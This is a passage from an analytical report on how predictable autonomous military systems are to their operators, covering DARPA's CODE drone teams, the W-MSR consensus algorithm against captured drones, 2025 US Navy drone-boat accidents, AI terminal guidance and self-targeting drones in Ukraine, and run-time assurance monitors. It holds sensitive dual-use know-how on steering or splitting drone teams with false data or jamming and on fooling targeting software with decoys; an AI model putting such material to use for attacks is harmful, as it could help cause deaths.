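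The programme covers ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots. Its software uses a vehicle's own sensors to learn how it behaves, and adjusts the control law when that behaviour changes. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes successful tests on Army robots at a range run by Sandia, a US national laboratory. The tests used hardware the size of a mobile phone.

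The latest published test took place on water in late 2025. Aurora Flight Sciences, working with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used uncrewed boats 1.5 and 5 metres long, which had to hold their positions relative to each other. Its system, FALCON, can either assist a human operator or act as the main controller. Unmanned Systems Technology gives the results:

| Control | Time in the safe zone | Recovery time compared with manual |
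|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% shorter |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% shorter |

The time spent outside the safe zone fell from 37% to 18% with AI assistance and to 6% with AI guidance. This makes the boat more predictable for someone on a nearby vessel, because what matters most to them is whether it stays where it should, and they can see that without knowing its control gains.

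The comparison was with a person steering by hand, though, and people are not very good at holding a small boat in position. A conventional autopilot with fixed gains might have achieved much of the same improvement. Half a century earlier, Thompson and Welsh had advised designers to make sure that an adaptive system offered distinct advantages over "a well-designed simpler flight control system".

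## Drone teams that carry on after losing or mistrusting members

Adaptive control is meant to save a single damaged aircraft, whereas a team of cheap drones can lose one and carry on if the others take over its work. A team without a leader has no single aircraft whose loss would stop it. But its drones have to agree among themselves on where to go and which drone does what, and a faulty or captured drone can feed the others false data. To predict what the team will do, an operator needs to know how its members reach agreement as well as how each one flies.

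### DARPA's CODE programme

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme produced software that lets existing uncrewed aircraft work as a team when an enemy disrupts their communications. In 2016 DARPA planned for one person to command a team that would search for, identify and engage targets against an unpredictable adversary. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon led the next round of test flights, at China Lake in California, and the final demonstration used Raytheon's software. The test aircraft was the RQ-23 Tigershark, which had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that would eventually carry CODE.

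DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human mission commander gave them objectives. The aircraft divided the work, searched for targets and carried out mock attacks on them, including targets that appeared without warning. A simulated air-defence network protected the targets, and the testers cut off communications and GPS for extended periods.

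In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft. Over four runs, the testers switched on various virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft achieved their objectives even without communications or GPS, though it gives no success rate.

The commander supervised the aircraft while the link worked. When it failed, the aircraft continued the mission plan without live direction, so the commander controlled them mostly through what they had received beforehand. J.C. Ledé of the Air Force Research Laboratory described CODE's tactics as "play-based", which made it fairly easy to create new tactics for each mission.

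Before CODE, each drone needed at least one operator, and a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, so its response was easy to predict. A CODE team can change its plan when a new target appears, so an operator who has lost contact knows the team's aim but not how it will divide the work. Six aircraft can divide six tasks, one each, in 720 ways. An operator who thought all of these equally likely would have about 9.5 bits of uncertainty. That uncertainty may not trouble a commander who only needs all six tasks done, but it would matter a great deal to a helicopter crew who had to cross one of the routes.

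### Agreeing when one member sends false data

A drone can receive false data even when its links are working. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem mathematically for any network whose members must agree on a number, such as a heading or a sensor reading.

The simplest way to agree is for each vehicle to keep averaging its own value with those of its neighbours, meaning the vehicles whose messages it receives. However, one vehicle can drag all the others to any value it likes just by repeating that value and never changing it. LeBlanc and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designers choose a number F, the most bad vehicles that the team should withstand. In each round, every honest vehicle, meaning one that follows the rules, does the following:

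1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

The vehicle doesn't need to work out which neighbour is bad, or to know anything about the network beyond its own neighbours.

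Suppose that F is 1 and five drones can all hear one another. Four are honest and have headings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees. The fifth, which an enemy has captured, reports 90. With equal weights, the first round goes as follows:

| Own heading | Discards | Averages | New heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 10 and 90 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 10 and 90 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
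| 16 | 10 and 90 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

In later rounds, the drone at 13 degrees turns to 13.75, then to about 13.94, and continues towards 14, where the others stay. With ordinary averaging, all four would have turned to 28.4 degrees in the first round and then gradually to 90.

W-MSR guarantees that every honest vehicle's value stays within the range of the honest starting values, here 10 to 16 degrees, as long as there are no more than F bad vehicles. If an honest vehicle kept a value higher than every honest one, it must already have discarded F values at least as high. All F + 1 of those values would have to come from bad vehicles, but there are at most F bad vehicles. The same argument works for low values. So every value that an honest vehicle keeps lies within the honest range, and so does the average of those values.

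This holds for any network, but it doesn't ensure that the vehicles agree. For that, each vehicle needs to hear from enough of the others. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that agreement is certain if and only if the network is "(F + 1, F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two groups of vehicles with no members in common, at least F + 1 vehicles across the two groups, or every vehicle in at least one of them, hear from at least F + 1 vehicles outside their own group. Roughly, this rules out groups whose members hear so little from outside that they discard all of it.

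Five fully connected drones meet the condition even for F = 2. No network can withstand bad vehicles that make up half the team or more, so a team of six can withstand at most two and a team of 30 at most 14. The theorem assumes that a bad vehicle sends the same false value to everyone, as it would in a broadcast. If it can send different values to different neighbours, the links among the honest vehicles alone must be robust enough, and designers can't know in advance which vehicles those will be.

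### Where the team will settle

The operator can't tell from the theorem where between 10 and 16 degrees the drones will settle, because that depends on the false report. They settle at 14 if the captured drone keeps reporting 90, and at 12 if it keeps reporting 0. A steady report of 16 brings them to about 14.2, so a plausible lie moves them slightly further than an absurd one. The algorithm is deterministic, so anyone who knew every message could calculate the result, but the operator doesn't know which messages are false.

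A sparser network can give a bad vehicle more influence. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 nodes, one of them bad, and noted that the bad node could steer the others to any value within the honest nodes' range by holding that value.

A few degrees of heading may not matter, but not every value within the range of honest values is safe. If some drones plan to pass a hill on the left and others on the right, each plan is safe, but the average leads into the hill. LeBlanc and colleagues recommend their guarantee for cases where the whole range is known to be safe. A designer has to establish this separately for each quantity the team agrees on.

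W-MSR also can't distinguish a false report from a true but unusual one. If the fifth drone were honest and had spotted a missile launcher at 90 degrees, the others would still discard its report. That drone would turn to 33 degrees after one round and soon match the others.

The drones can also discard an order from their commander. If the commander tells only one drone to turn to 90 degrees, the others will ignore that drone's heading. If two drones held the new heading, the rest would turn to it too, since each can discard only one of them. But an enemy who captured two drones could steer the team the same way. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a team using W-MSR will settle on a value chosen from outside. Encrypted orders would help the drones recognise their commander, though a captured drone may contain the keys.

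### Behaviour that appears only in the group

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody can find by examining one member's rules. W-MSR is a clear example because honest vehicles using it can fail to agree even when nothing is attacking them. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight vehicles in two groups of four, where each vehicle hears from everyone in its own group and two vehicles in the other. The network seems well connected, since splitting it would require losing five vehicles. But if F is 2 and the groups start with different values, each vehicle discards both values from the other group as extreme, and no vehicle ever changes its value. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) also warns that robots with too few neighbours may discard everything they hear.

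Losing one drone can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers set F to 2 for a team of five fully connected drones. One crashes, leaving four at 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees. Each has only three neighbours and may discard up to two values above its own and up to two below. The drones at 12 and 14 discard all three values they receive and stay where they are. The drone at 10 gradually joins the one at 12, and the drone at 16 joins the one at 14. The team has split in two, although all four drones are honest and every link between them works.

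So a team that is well protected against false data can cope badly with losses. The drones could reduce F when a member disappears, but they would first have to agree on how many were left. An enemy could also jam a few links to make healthy drones seem lost, causing the team to reduce F and weaken its protection against false data.

A drone team can fail even when a tester finds nothing wrong with each drone's software, so the team needs testing as a whole, but there are far too many cases to test them all. Six aircraft have 15 pairs, and if each pair's link can work or fail, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of links. Thirty aircraft, the largest team in CODE's 2018 tests, have 435 pairs and about 10¹³¹ patterns. Simulated aircraft let testers try bigger teams than they could afford to fly, but these only behave as their programmers expected.

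Checking the network condition directly is also slow, because the number of pairs of groups to consider grows from 301 for six vehicles to about 103 trillion for 30. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method, but they offered a way to build a robust network instead. Engineers start with a small robust team and let each new vehicle listen to at least 2F + 1 existing members, which is three if F is 1. The links don't all have to work all the time. In one simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine of every ten rounds, and the vehicles still agreed, but more slowly. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for the networks that achieve the greatest robustness with the fewest links. Using fewer links would help in combat, where bandwidth is scarce and an enemy can detect transmissions.

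The proof that honest drones stay within their starting range covers all 10¹³¹ patterns of links, of which a test programme could try only a tiny fraction. It makes sense for engineers to prove such limits where they can and to test the assumptions behind them, such as whether the software follows the algorithm and whether F is large enough.

Engineers often assess reliability with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of separate parts into a probability that the whole system fails. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) argues that this method doesn't suit an autonomous ship, which senses disturbances and responds to them. The paper calls for measures that follow a system over time and include the interactions among its parts. It discusses single ships, but its argument seems even stronger for a team, in which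 each vehicle also responds to what the others do.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to acquire thousands of aerial and maritime drones within two years. Its boats had three serious problems in tests during the spring and summer of 2025.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and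 potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. In reply to the coverage, Anduril wrote that it does fail "a lot".

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command" that turned its engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

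Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives more detail, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone was a GARC, a small boat made by BlackSea Technologies, with autonomy software from L3Harris. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It sped away from the towboat while still tied to it, then swerved from side to side. After the towboat capsized, the drone turned back towards it at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. He was not seriously injured.

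The 80-metre rule is sensible for a boat in open water, but a boat on a shorter tow rope can't obey it. Whoever wrote the rule presumably assumed that nobody would switch on the autonomous mode during a tow. The towboat's captain couldn't take control of the drone. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, as Endsley had recommended for flexible autonomy ten years earlier.

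In July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea made the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rode over the other.

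The cause of the collision is less clear than that of the capsizing. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million but did not explain why. The company defended its product.

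The accidents show how a response that is safe for one boat can be dangerous in a team. Stopping is often the best thing a confused boat can do by itself, but when other boats are moving quickly nearby, a stopped boat becomes an obstacle, and a dozen that stop together can block a whole exercise. The accidents don't show that an algorithm for agreement failed. The June accident involved one boat on a rope, and according to Manson, Replicator had not yet reached the stage of sending uncrewed boats to coordinate in an attack.

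The May failure also raises a doubt about any method that assumes a limited number of bad members. Suppose each of five drones independently has a 1% chance of going bad. The chance that two or more go bad is about one in 1,000, so F = 1 looks reasonable. But drones that run the same software can all go wrong together, as two Patriot radars can when the same interference affects both, and then no value of F helps.

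### Trials in 2026

The Navy kept using the boats. Sandboxx reports that GARCs running Lattice struck the *Peleliu*, a retired amphibious assault ship, during the 2026 RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific. That is a large improvement on idling outside a harbour, although the retired ship could not jam the boats or send them false data.

Other forces are testing teams in the air and on land. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, November 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat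 maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) describes the first formation flight of the US Air Force's new drone wingmen, which also practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range.

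## Jammed drones in Ukraine: surviving by needing the operator less

Ukraine's drones mostly operate without the kind of coordination that CODE tested. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found only small-scale experiments with drones that coordinate in swarms. Apart from consumer models, the most common drone is the small first-person-view (FPV) type, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Many FPV drones carry an explosive and blow up on impact.

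Jamming can cut such a drone off from its pilot shortly before it reaches the target. Ukraine and Russia have responded by moving more of the pilot's work onto the drone, so that losing the link matters less. Ukraine also wants to protect the pilots. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Russia has reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wanted pilots to be able to control drones from any city in the country. That would need a longer link, which would give an enemy more chances to break it, but a break would matter less if the drone could operate alone.

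### What moves on board

A pilot with a working radio link decides everything: the route, the target and whether to call off the attack. The main thing the pilot can't foresee is when the link will fail. A rough calculation shows why this tends to happen near the target. Suppose the target is 10 km from the pilot and has a jammer beside it. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Let r be the drone's distance from the jammer in kilometres, and A the pilot's advantage over the jammer from a stronger transmitter, a better antenna or a signal spread over many frequencies. The jammer drowns out the pilot's commands once

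A/(10 − r)² = 1/r², which gives r = 10/(1 + √A).

With an advantage of 100, the link fails about 900 metres from the target, when a drone flying at 25 metres per second still has 36 seconds to go. If a stronger jammer cuts the advantage to 25, the link fails at about 1.7 km. A drone diving towards the ground may also lose its signal behind hills or buildings, even when nobody is jamming it. Once the signal is lost, the drone may hover, drift or fall, depending on its settings, the wind and the last command it received.

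Satellite navigation lets a drone hold its position or fly to set coordinates without the pilot's commands. The human still chooses the destination, but must do so beforehand, and the drone will fly there whether or not the target is still there. Satellite signals are also weak and easy to jam. An enemy can also imitate them to send the drone to the wrong place. For the operator, this is worse than a receiver that stops working, just as a false signal did more harm than a missing one to the ship's navigation system described earlier.

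Visual navigation replaces the satellites with a camera. The drone can measure how the ground moves from one frame to the next and add up the movements, but small errors accumulate. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, the drone will be 400 metres off after 20 km. It can correct this by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, for The New York Times, that Russian drones examined by Ukrainian investigators in 2026 carried such pictures. Radio jamming doesn't affect this method, but snow, smoke or the destruction of a village might. The operator chooses the route and the pictures but can't easily tell whether the ground still matches them.

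The next step is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the attack. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts this last part at 100 to 1,000 metres. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone with this capability made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its AI helps pick out a target, locks on and guides the drone to impact, with or without a pilot and despite jamming.

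Here the human still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the link has failed. According to CSIS, the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. In the example above, the link failed at 900 metres, so a 300-metre lock would have come too late and a 1-km lock just in time. But a longer range also lengthens the time in which nobody can intervene. At 25 metres per second, that time rises from 12 seconds at 300 metres to 40 seconds at 1 km and 80 seconds at 2 km, which is long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside a tank or for the tank's crew to surrender.

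At long range, pilots may also be approving targets they can't see. One user quoted in Мартищенко's *Знайшов*, a report for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, was delighted that the AI could find a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot might not see it. The pilot then depends on the machine's identification, much as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado depended on a symbol.

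In the last step, the operator picks a place and the kinds of object to attack, and the drone searches there and chooses the target. Under American policy, such a drone would count as an autonomous weapon, but one that only follows a target its operator selected would not. The operator can no longer predict which object the drone will hit or who will be near it.

### A cable instead of autonomy

The main alternative is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable. The drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre, so a radio jammer can't interfere with them. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second. For the operator, this is the most predictable way to survive jamming, because the drone makes no new decisions.

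A fibre-optic drone can't fly farther than the length of its fibre, and the spool takes up weight that could have gone to a bigger battery or explosive charge. With 15 km of fibre and a target 12 km away, the pilot has 3 km left for going around a wood or looking for another target. Sharp turns and circling can tangle the fibre, and a branch can snap it. If it snaps, the pilot loses the link to the drone, as with a jammed radio. The enemy might also follow the fibre lying across the fields back towards the pilot.

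A cable therefore suits a single attack at moderate range, especially near friendly troops or civilians, where the pilot's ability to change their mind late matters most. It does little to reduce the number of pilots a force needs and doesn't help against targets beyond its reach. Combining the cable with terminal guidance would give the pilot full control while the fibre was intact, and the drone could still finish its attack if the fibre broke.

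### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

According to the best-known figures, from a CSIS report, autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees know the weapons well, but many also have a reason to want the technology to succeed.

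The two claims fit together. If each drone has a 15% chance of a hit and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is

1 − 0.85ⁿ.

For nine drones this is 77%, about the same as a single drone with a 75% chance. But the agreement doesn't confirm either figure, since both may come from the same interviews. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second.

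CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which matches a rise to 70–80% from 20%, the top of its range for manual drones. Starting from 10%, the improvement would be seven to eight times. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives a higher starting point, citing an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters that hit rates for manual drones had fallen to 30–50%. If that is the right comparison, terminal guidance improves the rate by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7.

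Both figures for manual drones could be right, because the rate depends on the pilot's skill, the target and the strength of the jamming. CSIS attributes the manual drones' failures to poor skills as well as electronic warfare, so some of the gain would appear even without jamming. It also says precision is not very high, and Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. This imprecision matters against a tank, because a strike that misses by two metres may do no damage.

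The success rate also depends on where counting starts. If half of all drones fail before they can lock on and 75% of the rest succeed, the rate is 75% counted from lock-on but 37.5% counted from launch. A fair trial would send drones with and without terminal guidance against the same kinds of target, under the same jamming and with equally skilled pilots, and count every launch. Until someone publishes such a trial, it is reasonable to believe that terminal guidance helps a lot, but not to plan an operation around an 80% success rate.

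### Who is fielding what

CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million it built that year. That is about 0.5%, too few to have much effect on the average hit rate. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that the true number may be much higher, and that Bondar estimated the military's goal for 2025 was AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought. If it met that goal, the average hit rate would rise from about 15% to 45%, assuming a rate of 15% without AI guidance and 75% with it. By October 2025, the ministry's aim had grown to machine vision on "100%" of frontline drones, according to Resilience Media's interview *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*.

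Deliveries of drone guidance modules have grown. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, whose software uses a camera to guide drones to their targets, had reportedly supplied more than 50,000 modules by early 2026. In August 2026, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал that drones with some autonomy were increasingly finishing their missions after jamming had cut their link to the operator (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

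Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes drones that people still fly by hand until neural networks take over for the last stretch. Valle considers full autonomy possible but hardly desirable militarily. Caspian Post's 2026 profile of Fedorov, *Enter the Killer Robots*, calls AI in Ukraine's weapons "still in its infancy" and most useful for recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank.

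### Drones that choose for themselves

Both sides have nevertheless used drones that select their own targets. The earliest reported case is a 2024 Ukrainian trial of a "Terminator mode", which the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones had no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist, adding that the company had not repeated the trial.

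Tom's Hardware reports that the trial used ten drones, and that piloted drones later flew over the area to check the results, which were put at "a couple of soldiers, one truck." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east, and treats it as unconfirmed. If the trial took place, it came before CSIS reported that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield.

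Kokhanovskyy was in effect claiming that the drones were predictable, since there is little doubt about what a weapon will do if it attacks everything in an area. But that is useful only to someone who knows who is in the area. The trial was also a poor test, because without video nobody could see what each drone attacked, what it ignored or why. The results would be little help in predicting what the next ten drones would do.

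The evidence is better for a Russian attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer reports that a small Molniya drone flew to a filling station its operators had selected, then chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching them and killed three civilians. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

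Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists reasons to think nobody was flying the drone. It was in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The missing antennas alone would prove little, because an operator can also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable. The software is stronger evidence, since Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted and its code showed the kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers in two other drones, but the analysis of the code comes from one side in the war.

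These attacks may have been more than a few isolated trials. Three days before the deaths, Костенко (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that Russia had started using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. According to Meduza, Ukraine said Russia had been testing them in the city since May, and Fedorov said Ukraine was testing its own self-targeting systems in Crimea. So drones that choose their own targets were in use by the second half of 2026, though terminal guidance against a target chosen by a pilot was much more common.

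### Lost locks, decoys and wrong targets

Terminal guidance can fail in ways that are hard for a pilot to foresee. If smoke or trees hide the target, the software has to give up, wait or search. Giving up wastes the drone, but searching may cause it to lock onto a similar vehicle nearby that nobody approved as a target. A feature meant to recover a lost lock can therefore turn terminal guidance into unintended target selection. The operator needs to know how long and how far the drone will search, and how closely a new object must match the original target.

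AI drones also have trouble with fast-moving and camouflaged targets, according to CSIS, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that they could not yet hit moving trucks. An operator can plan around a limit like that more easily than one that depends on the light, the background and how much of the truck is visible.

CSIS found that AI software could see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that developers needed a constant supply of new combat data as the enemy's deception improved. Each update may make the drone more accurate, but it also changes the drone's behaviour, so a pilot who has learned which shapes the software misidentifies may have to relearn them the following month.

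Ukrainian engineers also build on publicly available vision models, which saves time and money but exposes their drones to the attack on shared models that Feldman and colleagues described. A decoy that deceives the software may work on every drone that runs it, even if it would deceive only some human pilots.

Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts learned from the unencrypted data on them what the drones were looking for. A defender who knows that a drone targets propane tanks can cover the real tanks and put out decoys. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts the software on its own drones to make it harder for the enemy to copy. Encryption should also make it harder to learn what a captured drone was looking for, which would help keep the drone predictable to its owner but not to the enemy.

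The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia failed to get around a building on its way to the target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). People had sent it to a filling station. The deaths therefore do not show that the drone misidentified anything. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the wall or turned away on seeing the bystanders, but might equally have hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

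### Is a drone that finishes its attack more predictable?

There is a good argument that resilience makes these drones more predictable. A pilot who loses contact with an ordinary FPV drone does not know where it will come down. If the drone has locked onto a target, the pilot at least knows where it is heading. The counterargument is that letting the drone choose its target removes the last human check before someone dies.

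The entropy measure from the start of this report helps to separate the two cases. Suppose a drone hits with probability p. If it hits, it strikes one of n equally likely targets. If it misses, it comes down in one of m equally likely places. The operator's uncertainty about where it will end up is

H = h(p) + p log₂ n + (1 − p) log₂ m,

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether it will hit at all. The hit rates below are the midpoints of the CSIS ranges. The other numbers, 16 places for a miss and eight possible targets for the drone that chooses its own, are invented for the example.

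| Drone | Hit rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand under jamming | 15% | 4.0 bits |
| Locked on the pilot's target | 75% | 1.8 bits |
| Choosing among eight targets | 75% | 4.1 bits |

Terminal guidance removes more than half of the uncertainty, but letting the drone choose its target restores all of it. If the operator cares only about whether the drone will hit, the manual drone is the most predictable of the three, with 0.6 bits of uncertainty against 0.8 for the others, because it nearly always misses. Guidance makes it easier to predict where the drone will explode, which people nearby need to know.

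The human check also differs between the two guided drones. Once jamming cuts the radio link, a pilot can't correct an ordinary drone either, so locking onto a target the pilot chose removes no further check. It does make the pilot's last decision more likely to kill someone, because the drone now usually reaches the target. CSIS reports that operators can override the autonomous functions, so the pilot can still intervene while the link works. More of the check is lost if pilots get used to locking on early and stop watching. With a drone that chooses its own target, nobody sees the target and approves it.

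Federico Borsari of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that taking the human out of the loop need not be a problem if the weapon has the same information and firm rules the operator would have had, and cannot override those rules. Borsari also considers weapons with specific sets of targets and uncluttered surroundings largely predictable. Kramer reports a related argument that a weapon that can look before it strikes is safer than an artillery shell, which cannot.

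The comparison with a shell is fair when armies would otherwise shell the target, but many of these drones replace piloted drones, whose pilots could look at the target. Borsari's condition is also hard to meet. The operator of a drone over a city may notice a school bus or a white flag that nobody thought to include in the rules. Kramer argues more generally that a system that learns its rules from data can handle situations nobody anticipated, but that nobody can fully predict what it will do.

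Even commanders who accept that objection may not act on it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. Those incentives are strong because jamming can disrupt every function that still needs a link. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

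An operator can regain some predictability by limiting where and for how long the drone may search. If the area contains two possible targets instead of eight, the uncertainty in the example falls from 4.1 bits to 2.6. But someone has to know what will be in that area when the drone arrives. That may be possible for a trench that a reconnaissance drone has watched all morning, but it is much harder for a filling station in a city, where people and vehicles change every few minutes.

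## NASA and the Pentagon's Resilient Autonomy project: limits on a complex controller

Limiting a drone to a search area still lets its software choose where to go within that area. Run-time assurance applies a similar idea to flight. A simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller only when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. NASA, the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, based a joint project called Resilient Autonomy on this method. The project's software could adapt by choosing a new route or an emergency landing site, but its main job was to prevent a few kinds of disaster, whatever was flying the aircraft.

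### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The project grew out of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Endsley gave as an example of full autonomy. Research began in the mid-1980s. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, reports that the final tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Patriot, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 recoveries. The Air Force began installing the system in 2014 and had it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016.

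*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

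The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those, which implies that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. Counting a save always requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, but that judgment is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious.

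The system went into the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it in its Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, the Israeli news site Walla reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s.

### From one monitor to many

Between 2012 and 2017, NASA engineers restructured the F-16 software so they could adapt it to other aircraft, including small drones. They also began work on the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which added monitors for other hazards. Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA's Armstrong centre in California, described the aim in *Trustworthy Autonomy* as a "deterministic safety net" around a system that is not deterministic. In a deterministic system, the same inputs always produce the same output.

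The idea appealed to the FAA because its usual methods of approving software don't suit programs that learn. Hook and Skoog sum up the agency's reaction as "Eureka" in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. A working group at ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the approach into *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), known as F3269. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers functions other than flight control and can also apply to parts of crewed aircraft.

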